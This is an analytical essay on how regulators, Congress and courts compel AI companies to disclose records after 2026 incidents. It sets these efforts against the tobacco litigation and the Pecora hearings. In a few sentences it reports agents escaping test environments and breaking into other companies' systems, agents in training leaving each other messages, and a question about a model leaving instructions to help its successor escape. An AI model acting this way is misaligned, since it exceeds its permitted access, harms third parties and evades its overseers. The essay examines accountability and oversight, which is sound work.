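On August 10 Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, sent letters to OpenAI, Anthropic and House Speaker Mike Johnson. According to *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the letter to OpenAI, which Casar led with Doris Matsui, had 29 signatures, and the one to Anthropic had 22. Anthropic's agents had reportedly broken into three companies during its own security tests.

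The letters to the companies contained 23 numbered questions, with answers due on August 24. The members asked how the agents had got out of their test environments, how OpenAI had monitored them, and what Anthropic had changed since its own breaches. *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that they also asked whether a model had left instructions to help the next one escape its constraints. OpenAI staff had given grounds for that question five days earlier, when they told the Black Hat conference that agents in training had been leaving each other messages.

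In the letter to Johnson, the signatories asked for public hearings at which the heads of the largest AI companies would testify under oath about what caused the incidents, whether the companies had been negligent, and what regulation would prevent a repeat. Only Johnson and the Republican committee chairs could schedule such a hearing. Johnson had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in June, when Altman was urging Congress to fund AI testing and not to require approval of new models. He called the meeting very good and productive. Stanciuc saw no sign on the day of the letter that Johnson had changed his position.

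OpenAI published its long technical report on August 26, two days after Casar's deadline, and it covered some of the same topics. The letters probably had little influence on the report, because OpenAI had reached its agreement with the outside reviewers on July 29, almost two weeks before Casar wrote, and its own investigation was already under way.

### Senator Hawley's investigation

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had more leverage because he belonged to the majority and chaired the Senate subcommittee on disaster management. On September 10 he announced an investigation of OpenAI, with 16 questions for Altman to answer by October 1. He also wanted a wide range of documents about the incident and the company's internal policies, according to *OpenAI faces GOP-led Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach* (Solender and Curi, 2026). *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*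 (Kapko, 2026) reported that the request covered detailed internal communications and the reasoning behind leaders' decisions.

These are the right documents to ask for, since neither OpenAI's report nor the outside review explains how leaders made their decisions. Hawley criticized both, writing that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" and that the reviewers had "limited visibility" into what led to the attack and what followed it.

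Hawley called the decision to continue testing "reckless". As Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, the evidence for this came from OpenAI. The company had volunteered both the early warnings and its decision to resume testing in July. If it had kept quiet about those warnings, Hawley would have had less to investigate. Other companies may draw the unfortunate lesson that a detailed incident report invites a Senate inquiry. An investigator can weaken this incentive to stay quiet by also questioning companies that have disclosed little.

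OpenAI first responded through its spokesperson, Nate Evans, who said that the company had "conducted an extensive investigation and published a detailed report", according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). His statement did not answer a request for the material behind the report. The same day, Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator, asked Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies enough information to assess the risks of OpenAI's models. Compliance was also voluntary, but it would have put the evidence before specialists, who are better placed than a subcommittee's staff to interpret it.

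Hawley's letter did not compel OpenAI to do anything, and the news coverage of his investigation mentions no subpoena. He will lose the chair when Democrats take over the Senate in January. A Democratic successor could continue, widen or drop the investigation.

### The California subpoena

CBS News reports that California's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI over a series of incidents involving its models (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). The Hugging Face attack fell below the state's threshold for a mandatory incident report, but the attorney general can investigate without a reportable incident.

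The office enforces Senate Bill 53, which also requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish and bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It can therefore ask whether OpenAI kept its published safety commitments. It also enforces the state's consumer protection laws and supervises charities, including the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Together, these powers let it examine more of the company than any other authority that has demanded records so far.

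State law lets the attorney general issue subpoenas before filing a lawsuit and ask a court to enforce them. It also restricts what investigators may disclose from private records they obtain this way. The public is therefore most likely to see the evidence if the state sues or settles.

### The FTC's demands

The FTC began its investigation in the summer and confirmed it around the start of October. It then sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) first reported the demands on October 15. An agency spokesperson confirmed them and declined to say more, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

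Each demand ran to more than 50 pages. The FTC asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. This description comes from one unnamed person familiar with the investigation, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026).

On October 26 the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Its spokesperson said that individuals at other AI companies had received similar demands but did not name them (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic told investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design.

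The request for marketing materials reflects the FTC's legal powers. The agency has no general mandate over AI safety, but it can act against business practices that are deceptive or unfair to consumers. A practice is deceptive if it misleads consumers about something that matters to them, and unfair if it causes substantial injury that they could not reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. To bring a case over safety, the FTC would probably have to compare what a company told customers with what its staff knew.

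This suits some incidents better than others. The leak of ChatGPT users' images is an ordinary consumer privacy matter. The attack on Hugging Face fits less well, because an unreleased research model carried it out during an internal test, and no customer had bought the model or relied on a claim about it. The FTC can still ask for the test records, since investigators have wide latitude over what may be relevant. But it has less reason to pursue dangers from models that a company uses only internally, even though some of the most serious risks may arise there.

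### Why the FTC keeps records private and a committee can publish them

Federal law generally bars the FTC from showing outsiders the documents a company hands over under a civil investigative demand unless the company consents, and the public cannot get them through a freedom of information request. The FTC can use the documents in a lawsuit, where some may become public, but the company can ask the judge to seal them.

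A company that wants the FTC to narrow a demand can petition the commission, and those petitions are normally public. Most companies prefer to negotiate privately with FTC staff, so outsiders may not find out what the agency asked for, let alone what it received. In an earlier investigation, the FTC sent OpenAI a 20-page demand in 2023, and the public knows its contents because the Washington Post obtained a copy.

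Congress did not apply these limits to itself. The Constitution protects members of Congress from lawsuits over their legislative work, which includes publishing evidence in a committee report. The FTC's confidentiality rules also allow the agency to give a company's documents to a congressional committee, as long as it notifies the company. A committee chair who wants OpenAI's or Anthropic's answers could therefore ask the FTC for them. The agency might object that disclosure would damage an open investigation, and the chair might have to accept a delay or a private briefing.

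### What the public has learned so far

The public has so far learned almost nothing new about the risks of AI models from the demands on OpenAI and Anthropic. No internal log, email or test result that either company handed over in response has appeared in the press. Public knowledge of the 2026 incidents comes from the companies' own reports, the outside reviewers, the victims and journalists. Reuters, for example, reported that OpenAI had switched off monitoring systems during earlier tests, which is directly relevant to one of Casar's questions.

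This is weak evidence about whether compulsion works. The House letters were not compulsory. The FTC's demands were less than eight weeks old in early December, whereas the Senate waited fourteen months for its first large delivery of documents from Backpage. The FTC and California may also have learned a great deal that they cannot yet disclose.

### The questioning of Nvidia's executives

House committees moved much faster against Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train large AI models. They were looking into the smuggling of those chips to China in breach of US export controls. They were especially interested in Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer that US export officials were investigating, and in the undisclosed relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive.

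On November 12, the chairmen of the House committees on foreign affairs, China and intelligence wrote for the second time to Jensen Huang and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter. They asked both men to confirm by the following evening that they would give interviews, "or a subpoena will be issued", according to IANS's *House Republicans threaten former Nvidia chief executive Huang subpoena* (2026). IANS added that the letters listed subjects for questioning and were not findings of wrongdoing. Five days later, the chairmen announced that both men had "voluntarily agreed to appear", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Jensen Huang and Nvidia Agree to Appear Before Congress* (2026).

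The committees questioned Huang under oath behind closed doors for nearly 12 hours on December 1, and questioned Teter the next day. On December 3 Huang testified publicly before the Senate Banking Committee. The House chairmen published the transcript of the closed-door interview on December 4, 22 days after the subpoena threat, through the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). It ran to 253 pages, according to NPR's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026).

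The chairmen were lucky in their timing. Both parties were angry with Nvidia, and its leadership was in turmoil because the board had accepted Huang's resignation on November 11 and reinstated him before the end of the month. Getting two people to appear is also much easier than obtaining several years of internal records. A company with a stable board and some allies in Congress might have refused in the belief that the chairmen would not issue a subpoena, or at least waited for one.

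The committees counted 138 instances of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know" in the transcript, according to PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026). These counts do not show whether Huang was being evasive, and the questions themselves are more informative. Huang could not say how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, how much revenue they brought in, what checks Nvidia had made on the customer, or why it stopped selling to it, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). Nvidia's files should contain most of the answers. At the hearing, the Senate committee's chairman, Tim Scott, told Huang he would demand that Nvidia preserve all its records on the matter, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*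 (2026).

The oath made Huang more careful. In 2025 he had said publicly that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". In December he said he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny them, but he would not say whether he stood by his earlier statement. The committee's summary presents this as an admission that smuggling exists, which slightly overstates his testimony, since he was talking about reports he had read.

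Huang also testified repeatedly that Teter was responsible for export compliance and customer checks. Teter's interview was scheduled for the next day, so the committee could ask him about this directly. His interview was the more informative of the two, judging by the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026).

Teter said a senior Commerce Department official, Jeffrey Kessler, sent him draft national security conditions for selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China around early 2026. Teter shared the draft with Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, collected their edits, and presented their position on a call with US agencies at Kessler's request. He also said he had ordered a stop to sales to Megaspeed in October 2025. But he indicated that Nvidia may not have told the manufacturers that distribute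 its products in Southeast Asia about a later block on other companies in Alice Huang's network.

This is important information about how export policy works, and neither Nvidia nor the Commerce Department had much reason to volunteer it. The summary needs careful reading, though, because the committee's Republican majority wrote it. One heading says Chinese military companies "helped write" the conditions, but the text under it describes companies proposing edits and does not say whether the government adopted any.

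The Nvidia interviews revealed nothing about how AI models behave, but they suggest that a committee investigating an AI lab would learn more by questioning the people who handled an incident, such as OpenAI's on-call staff, than by questioning the chief executive alone. They also suggest that the committee would do better to get the records before the interviews, because it is harder for witnesses to claim plausibly that they forgot a decision when they are shown the relevant email.

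### What Elon Musk's lawsuit uncovered

A private lawsuit has so far exposed more of OpenAI's internal records than any of these official demands. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later left, sued it in 2024, claiming that it had abandoned its nonprofit mission. He needed a claim that a judge would allow to proceed and the money to pursue it, but not the support of a committee chair or an agency.

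Musk's lawyers used discovery to obtain sworn testimony from Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, about a 52-page memo he had sent to independent directors before the board briefly removed Altman in 2023. In the memo, Sutskever accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". The court file also included private journal entries by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who had worried in 2017 about saying he was committed to the nonprofit and then turning the organisation into a company.

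OpenAI is very unlikely to have published such candid material by choice. Most of it concerns money, control and whether executives trusted each other, because those were the issues in the case. It has some bearing on safety, since outsiders depend on what OpenAI's leaders tell them, but it reveals little about what the models can do. Musk runs a competing AI company, and his lawyers were looking for evidence to win the case. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, which left the main question about OpenAI's mission undecided, but the records stayed public.

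The transcripts of the July attack could become evidence in a different lawsuit, brought by someone the agents harmed, such as Hugging Face or one of its users. But that plaintiff might prefer a quick settlement to a long fight over documents.

### Is the FTC targeting Anthropic?

In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic warned investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny. The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on the day the company began pitching the sale to investors. Curi wrote that the administration's focus on Anthropic appeared to confirm the warning.

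There are decent grounds for suspicion. The company had already clashed with the Trump administration in early 2026, when the Defense Department labelled it a supply-chain risk after it refused to lift certain limits on military use of its models. President Trump had also removed the FTC's Democratic commissioners in 2025, so the commission had no Democrat to object to an unfair investigation. And OpenAI's executives would have been the obvious first witnesses if the order had depended on the severity of the known incidents.

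But the evidence that Anthropic was targeted is weak. OpenAI received a document demand of about the same length at the same time. The FTC says that people at other companies have also had to testify, and OpenAI's executives may be among them. Anthropic's warning is not neutral evidence, because companies list every risk they can think of in such filings, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits.

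The case for investigating these companies does not depend on the FTC's motives. Both have acknowledged that their agents broke into other organisations' systems. Casar, Hawley and Van Hollen, who agree on little else, all asked for an explanation, as did California, whose Democratic leaders do not want to help the administration. Probably, an investigation was justified and the FTC's handling of it deserves watching. If the FTC takes testimony only from Anthropic, or settles with OpenAI on much easier terms for similar conduct, the charge that it targeted Anthropic will look far stronger.

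A company that believes an investigation is political will contest more of the agency's requests and hand over fewer records, and much of the public will discount the agency's findings. Confidentiality makes this worse, because outsiders cannot compare the two demands to see whether the FTC treated the companies alike.

### Plans for the 2027 Congress

Many Democrats have already said what they would investigate once they control Congress. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks their statements. It has categories for AI companies, data centres, surveillance and several other subjects, but its latest entries, from November 22 and 23, are all about Nvidia.

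Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming Speaker, promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of Nvidia and the Commerce Department. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, said Nvidia's executives and board still owed Congress answers about export controls. She also wants to know which officials supported Huang's reinstatement. Senator Andy Kim called for sworn testimony from Huang and two cabinet members, Howard Lutnick and Scott Bessent. Robert Garcia, the senior Democrat on the House Oversight Committee, objected to the president's involvement in the board's decision.

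The Nvidia affair appeals to a new majority because it involves a famous executive, a foreign adversary and a possible scandal in the administration. Some Republicans also support pursuing it, which makes enforcement easier. But committees have few investigators, who can't read OpenAI's incident logs while they spend months on chip exports. Testimony from cabinet members may take even longer to get, since the president can claim executive privilege.

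A chair who wanted to examine AI incidents could start with Casar's 23 questions and Hawley's 16. Starting early would help because a House subpoena issued in February 2027 would have almost two years before it lapsed, longer than the Senate needed to defeat Backpage. The records should still exist, at least at OpenAI and Anthropic, because a company that destroys documents after receiving an FTC demand for them risks prosecution for obstruction.

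## Tobacco: hearings, leaked papers and court discovery

Tobacco is the standard example of an industry concealing risks it knew about. For decades, US cigarette makers publicly denied that smoking caused cancer or that nicotine was addictive, while their own scientists and lawyers wrote the opposite in private. In 1994, seven executives swore at a House hearing that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. That hearing is the best-remembered moment, but it produced very few of the companies' internal records. Most came out through lawsuits, and some through a paralegal who copied them in secret.

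| Channel | Dates | Amount | Main contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henry Waxman's House hearings | Spring 1994 | Sworn testimony, few documents | Denials under oath that later documents contradicted |
| Brown & Williamson papers | Public from May 1994 | About 4,000 pages | Evidence that one company had privately called nicotine addictive in 1963 |
| Former employees | April 1994 to early 1996 | Testimony from a few scientists | An inside account of research the companies had stopped |
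| Discovery in Minnesota's lawsuit | August 1994 to May 1998 | About 35 million pages | Records from the whole industry, going back to the 1950s |
| House Commerce Committee subpoenas | December 1997 to April 1998 | 834 documents, then about 39,000 | Publication of records the companies had called privileged |

### The 1994 hearings and the former employees

Waxman, a California Democrat, chaired the House subcommittee on health and the environment. On April 14, 1994, he questioned the heads of seven tobacco companies at a hearing (transcript in PBS's *Nicotine and Tobacco*). They rejected the claim that nicotine was addictive, denied raising nicotine levels and said they were still not convinced that smoking caused lung cancer or heart disease, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cigarette Chiefs Steadfastly Deny Smoking Kills* (1994).

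It is unclear whether Waxman had to compel the executives to come. The Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Testimony* says he subpoenaed them, but in the PBS transcript Andrew Tisch of Lorillard mentions only a letter announcing the hearing.

The industry had been making the same denials for decades, so the public learned little about cigarettes that day. The oath mattered more, because it exposed the executives to a charge of perjury. Waxman's subcommittee also got the head of Philip Morris to agree to release a former company scientist, Victor DeNoble, from a confidentiality agreement. Two weeks later DeNoble told the subcommittee that rats in his laboratory had pressed levers to give themselves nicotine, and that Philip Morris had stopped him from publishing the results.

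Jeffrey Wigand, who had run research at Brown & Williamson until 1993, secretly helped the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with its own investigation of nicotine. In November 1995 he testified in Mississippi's lawsuit against the industry. CBS had recorded an interview with him but held it back for months, fearing Brown & Williamson would sue.

Former employees could explain what the companies had been doing and tell investigators what to look for, but the companies could attack them personally. Brown & Williamson, for example, circulated a long dossier on Wigand's character. Documents were harder to discredit. A law firm's paper that emerged in 1998 supported part of DeNoble's account. It suggested that Philip Morris had closed the nicotine programme because its lawyers thought the research could hurt the company in court. The paper is imperfect evidence, though, because the legal analysis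 it cites dates from July 1984, after DeNoble had lost his job.

### The Brown & Williamson papers

Merrell Williams was a paralegal at a Louisville law firm that worked for Brown & Williamson, the third-largest US cigarette maker. He secretly copied about 4,000 pages of the company's files. In May 1994 Stanton Glantz, a professor of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, received a set of the copies from someone using the name "Mr. Butts", as PBS's *A Package from Mr. Butts* recounts. Newspapers were already reporting on the documents.

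In a 1963 memo, Brown & Williamson's general counsel wrote, "We are, then, in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug." A few weeks before the memo became public, the company's chief executive swore under oath that he believed nicotine was not addictive.

To get the papers back, the company obtained subpoenas on May 17 against Waxman, his colleague Ron Wyden and several news organisations, according to Judge Greene's opinion in *Maddox v. Williams* (1994). Greene threw out the demands on the two congressmen, and an appeals court upheld his decision in *Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp. v. Williams* (1995), in an opinion by Judge Silberman. Greene called the constitutional protection for legislative work an "insuperable obstacle" to taking documents from Congress, as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The Speech or Debate Clause*. Williams had no such protection. His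 old firm had sued him in September 1993, as Silberman noted.

Brown & Williamson also failed to remove the papers from the university's library, where Glantz had deposited them. The collection soon grew to roughly 10,000 pages. According to Glantz's account in Times Higher Education's *Stubbing out the truth*, the additions included documents the company had released to answer bad press and others it had produced at Congress's request.

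### Why the hearings stopped, and the perjury inquiry

Republicans won the House in November 1994. When they took over in January, Waxman lost the subcommittee chair and his subpoena power with it. The new chairman of the full committee was Thomas Bliley of Virginia, one of tobacco's "staunchest allies in Congress", according to the Deseret News' *Tobacco firms ordered to turn over papers* (1997). His district included Richmond, where Philip Morris was a major employer. The investigation lapsed without needing a committee vote, because Bliley had no wish to continue it.

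Waxman could still speak on the House floor, where in July 1995 he read out passages from internal Philip Morris papers. A week later, in *Tobacco and America's Youth* (Waxman, 1995), he told the House that the Justice Department had confirmed it would convene a grand jury to consider perjury charges against the executives. The combination of testimony and leaked papers had prompted this inquiry, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Deal Caught in Snag*.

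The inquiry ended in September 1999 without charges against any of the seven executives. They had testified about what they believed, and experts used the word "addiction" in more than one sense, so a prosecutor would have had to prove that each man privately held a different opinion. Questions about facts would have been riskier for them, because investigators could disprove an executive's claim that he never received a report by finding a copy with his initials on it.

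### Discovery in Minnesota

Smokers had been suing the industry since 1954, and the companies had never paid any of them. One reason was that the suits were expensive to pursue. A lawyer for R.J. Reynolds boasted in 1988 that the company won by forcing its opponents to spend all their money. The law firm behind the most successful suit of the 1980s asked to withdraw after ten years, partly because of the expense.

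Minnesota was a much stronger opponent. The state and the health insurer Blue Cross sued in August 1994 to recover the cost of treating smokers. Walburn (1999), in *The Role of the Once-confidential Industry Documents*, recalls that her team suspected the best records were still hidden, although many lawyers thought the leaked papers and earlier lawsuits had already yielded everything useful. Minnesota obtained about 35 million pages, compared with about 1.7 million from the lawsuits of the 1980s.

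Brown & Williamson had produced 1,350 pages in earlier cases and gave Minnesota more than four million. Philip Morris went from about 140,000 pages to more than six million, and its British competitor BAT went from none to several million. These figures come from *Decades of Deceit* (Ciresi, Walburn and Sutton, 1999). The three lawyers had represented Minnesota and were proud of the result, but the settlement put the documents in public depositories where others could check the figures.

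The companies resisted at every stage. Their lawyers claimed not to understand terms such as "smoking and health" and "addictive". Minnesota's most useful early victory was getting the indexes that industry lawyers had built in the 1980s to manage their files. This took 16 months, eight court orders and appeals as far as the US Supreme Court, but afterwards the companies could no longer be vague about which documents they had.

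Much of what the tobacco companies delivered was junk, including thousands of pages on beetles that eat tobacco. Minnesota's lawyers read the collection page by page and copied one or two percent of it. Other states then used those copies in their own lawsuits.

The hardest fight was over privilege. The companies withheld more than 230,000 documents as privileged and wanted a separate ruling on each. Judge Kenneth Fitzpatrick estimated, using a smaller total, that one person would need 12,500 hours to look quickly at every document. He instead had the documents sorted into categories, and a court-appointed lawyer, called a special master, sampled each category.

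The special master rejected many of the privilege claims. Some documents were scientific research, which does not become legal advice when a company sends it through its lawyers. Others fell under the crime-fraud exception, which removes privilege from communications that further a crime or fraud. In February 1998, during the trial, he recommended releasing about 39,000 documents. The companies appealed until April 6, when the US Supreme Court refused to intervene. The companies settled for about $6.6 billion on May 8, just before the case went to the jury.

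The documents Minnesota obtained showed that the whole industry had taken part in the concealment. In 1958, three British scientists toured the US companies and reported that, with one exception, the people they met believed smoking caused lung cancer. A Reynolds scientist reviewed the evidence on lung cancer in 1955, and the company kept the review in its lawyers' files for more than forty years. A 1974 presentation to Reynolds' board defined the "young adult" market as ages 14 to 24.

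Hurt, a doctor who testified for Minnesota, was most surprised by evidence that tobacco companies had spent three decades altering the chemical form of nicotine so that smokers absorbed it faster. Hurt wrote in *The Influence of the Minnesota Tobacco Trial on the Healthcare Community* (1999) that few people outside the industry had known of this.

A Reynolds lawyer replied that every industry has people who "write down dumb things". That is a fair warning about any set of documents chosen by an opponent, and the companies made a similar complaint in court. But according to Ciresi and colleagues, the special master found that the companies had offered nothing from their own files to show that the selection was unrepresentative.

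### The House subpoenas of 1997 and 1998

In June 1997 the largest tobacco companies and a group of state attorneys general agreed on a national settlement that needed legislation to take effect, which brought Bliley's committee back to tobacco. While reviewing the settlement, Bliley asked for 834 documents that Minnesota's special master had found were not protected.

The companies refused. Bliley issued subpoenas on December 4, gave the companies 24 hours to comply and threatened them with contempt, according to the House Committee on Commerce's *Report on the Activity of the Committee on Commerce* (1999). The documents arrived the next day, eleven days before Fitzpatrick ordered the companies to give them to Minnesota. Bliley got the documents far sooner than the Senate later got Backpage's, because the companies wanted his help with the settlement and because a court official had already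 identified the records and rejected the privilege claims.

He subpoenaed the 39,000 documents in February 1998 but waited for the Supreme Court to act before enforcing the subpoena. On April 6 he told the companies that the committee rejected their privilege claims, and they delivered the documents that day. He put most of them online on April 22. After further review, the committee kept just 39 confidential.

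Congress's main contribution at this stage was to publish the documents. Minnesota's public depository did not yet offer them, so Ciresi and colleagues had to direct readers to the House website. By May, anyone with an internet connection could read most of the 39,000 documents. A judge in Washington State nevertheless refused that month to make the companies give them to the state's lawyers, according to the Washington State Attorney General's Office's *Superior Court judge denies state access to 39,000 tobacco industry documents* (1998).

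The companies also posted their own documents, as executives had promised at a House hearing in January. CBS News reported that Minnesota's attorney general called this a "PR stunt" because the companies were still fighting to withhold the 39,000 documents.

### What followed

President Clinton responded to the April release by urging Congress to pass tobacco legislation that year (The White House, *Statement by the President*, 1998). The Senate abandoned the main bill in June.

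In November 1998, 46 states settled with the largest companies for about $206 billion over 25 years, in a deal that did not need congressional approval. Minnesota and three other states had settled separately. The companies accepted limits on marketing, closed their main trade groups and agreed to keep publishing documents from lawsuits. The UCSF Industry Documents Library's *Minnesota Documents* describes the Minnesota selection as the foundation of the litigation that led to this settlement.

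The FDA's effort to regulate cigarettes took longer. In 1996 the agency claimed authority over them as devices for delivering a drug, relying partly on industry documents about nicotine. In 2000 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 against the agency. The majority accepted that smoking was a grave danger but held that Congress had never given the FDA this power, so better evidence about what the companies knew could not have changed the result.

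The Justice Department had meanwhile sued the companies under a civil racketeering law. In 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler found that they had conspired for decades to deceive the public about smoking's dangers, nicotine and their marketing to young people. The government had sought $280 billion, but an appeals court had ruled that the law did not allow such a payment. Kessler ordered the companies to publish corrective statements, which they delayed until 2017.

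Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco in June 2009. Waxman, who by then chaired the full committee, sponsored the bill. Under the law, the agency cannot ban cigarettes or make companies remove all the nicotine, but companies must send it new documents about their products' health effects. The FDA now routinely gets the kind of material that Minnesota had to sue for.

The public record still has gaps. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration*, a study based on the archive, notes that companies continue to withhold some important documents as privileged or confidential. Nobody knows how many documents the companies destroyed. One Philip Morris research official wrote in a note that if important letters had to be sent to his home, he would "act on them and destroy".

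### How much did Congress cause?

Waxman's 1994 hearings probably increased public support for the new lawsuits rather than causing them. Ciresi and colleagues say the revelations of 1994, including the hearings, "ignited" the lawsuits, and this is decent evidence because, as trial lawyers, they had more reason to exaggerate their own role than Waxman's. But Williams had copied the papers by 1993, Mississippi's lawyers had been planning the first state lawsuit since that year, and the FDA had begun its work on nicotine before the executives testified.

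Litigation deserves most of the credit for the documents and the 1998 settlement. Even Bliley's subpoenas depended on it, because he requested records that a court had already found and sorted. Waxman had no list of such records in 1994, and he lost his chairmanship before he could assemble one.

Congress deserves more credit for the 2009 law, which no court could have enacted. The documents had been public for a decade by then, so their release does not explain why the law passed when it did. Democrats controlled both chambers and the presidency, and Philip Morris, the largest tobacco company, supported the bill.

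### How well the comparison fits AI

The comparison with AI is weakest on what the companies knew. Tobacco executives had a settled finding about a product that changed little, so a report from 1958 was still damaging forty years later. AI developers often do not know how their own models will behave, and a subpoena can uncover only the risks that a company already knows about.

Delay would also do more harm in an AI investigation than in the tobacco litigation. Minnesota waited more than three and a half years for its last large set of documents. After that long, an AI investigator might be reading about models the company had already retired.

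Tobacco companies publicly denied the danger of their products, whereas the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement in 2023 that treated human extinction from AI as a serious risk. An inquiry is therefore more likely to find specific warnings that managers ignored than a secret belief that AI is dangerous. Discovery against OpenAI has already produced candid material about its executives but little about its models.

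The Minnesota rulings on privilege apply fairly well to AI companies. A company that sent its safety tests through outside lawyers would have trouble persuading a court that the results were legal advice, and if there were evidence of fraud, it could lose the privilege even for its lawyers' own analysis.

Perhaps the closest parallel is the tobacco companies' efforts to avoid learning more. Reynolds opened an animal laboratory in 1967, and early tests found emphysema in mice that had inhaled smoke. In 1970 Reynolds closed the laboratory and dismissed 26 scientists. It gave business reasons, but a memo from BAT's files attributed the closure to a "tacit agreement" among the heads of the US companies not to do such research in-house. The special master concluded that the companies had probably agreed to limit research on smoking and health.

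An AI company could likewise decide against a test because it feared the result or a delayed release. A law that requires companies to report test results would not reveal that decision, because there would be no result to report. But the proposal for the test and management's reply would probably still be in the company's email, which an investigator could subpoena.

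## Wall Street after two crashes: the Pecora investigation and the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission

Congress investigated Wall Street after the crash of 1929 and again after the crisis of 2008, both times with subpoena power. The first inquiry, a Senate investigation run by its lawyer, Ferdinand Pecora, helped shape laws that still govern American securities markets. The second, an expert commission, published its report six months after the main reform became law. Both inquiries got plenty of documents, unlike the tobacco investigators, who spent years fighting for them. The more important differences between the two are when the documents arrived and how investigators used them.

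| | Pecora investigation | Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | March 1932 to June 1934; Pecora joined in January 1933 | July 2009 to February 2011 |
| Members | Senators on the banking committee | Ten private citizens, six chosen by Democrats and four by Republicans |
| Main questioner | Pecora | The commissioners, in turn |
| Cost | About $250,000, or some $4 million in 2010 prices | A little under $10 million |
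| Main laws | Securities Act (May 1933), Glass-Steagall Act (June 1933), Securities Exchange Act (June 1934) | Dodd-Frank Act (July 2010) |
| Final report | June 16, 1934 | January 27, 2011 |

### How Pecora got the banks' records

The Senate inquiry went badly for its first eleven months. Bankers refused its requests for internal records and witnesses easily evaded its questions, according to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Subcommittee on Senate Resolutions 84 and 239 (The Pecora Committee)*. The committee fired its first two lawyers. The third resigned because the committee would not give him broad subpoena powers, according to a National Archives guide to Senate records.

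Pecora, a former New York prosecutor, took over on January 24, 1933, less than six weeks before the old Congress ended. The committee had hired him to write its final report, but he found the investigation so incomplete that he asked to reopen it.

According to the Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight*, Pecora liked to walk into a bank, hand over a subpoena himself and wait for the papers, which his staff then copied through the night. Kuttner (2026), a journalist and former investigator for the same committee, adds that Pecora was good at bluffing and obtained records of board meetings that the banks' lawyers might have been able to withhold.

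Pecora's first big witness was Charles Mitchell, the chairman of National City Bank, now Citibank. *The Hellhound of Wall Street* (Perino, 2012) recounts that Pecora had no chance to interview Mitchell beforehand, so he had to rely on the bank's papers. The senators sometimes interrupted but mostly let Pecora run the questioning, and he could take a witness through a document line by line. He also banned photographers from the room because, he said, they unsettled witnesses. The ban also gave senators less reason to perform.

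### What the hearings revealed about National City and Morgan

National City was one of the country's two largest banks. It sold stocks and bonds through a sister company, the National City Company, whose salesmen relied on the bank's reputation for safety. Pecora made the company's president, Hugh Baker, read aloud a 1923 internal memo that described Peru's "flagrant disregard of guarantees" on earlier debts. Despite the memo, the company had sold investors about $90 million of Peruvian bonds, and Peru defaulted in 1931.

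Other records concerned Cuba. By 1927 the bank's loans to Cuban sugar producers had gone bad. The bank raised $50 million by issuing shares and, without telling the investors, moved the money to the sister company to buy control of sugar businesses.

Mitchell also admitted that he had sold bank shares to a family member at a loss to avoid income tax for 1929, when he earned $1.2 million. He resigned within days. A jury later acquitted him of criminal tax evasion, but the government recovered the tax and a penalty in a civil case.

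J.P. Morgan & Co. was harder to investigate because it was a private partnership that bank examiners did not inspect. When Pecora arrived with a list of questions, the firm's lawyer, John W. Davis, objected that the Senate had no authority to ask about the firm's capital, according to Time's *Caveat Venditor*. The committee went back to the Senate, which on April 4 extended the inquiry to the whole business of banking. In June the Senate widened it again to cover individual transactions, including ones that affected people's taxes. Few inquiries can get their terms of reference changed this quickly, and a statutory inquiry in Britain would have to ask the minister.

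At the Morgan hearings in May and June 1933, the committee examined partnership papers that even Davis had never seen, according to Time's *Wealth on Trial*. The papers gave J.P. Morgan Jr. the final say over the firm. The committee kept each partner's share of the profits confidential, but it published a list of favoured clients who had been allowed to buy shares at $20 when the public price was $35, including the aviator Charles Lindbergh and Senator William McAdoo, according to *Repercussions* (1933) in New Zealand's Evening Post. These discounted sales were legal, and nobody outside the firm and its friends had known about them.

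### How closely the new laws followed the evidence

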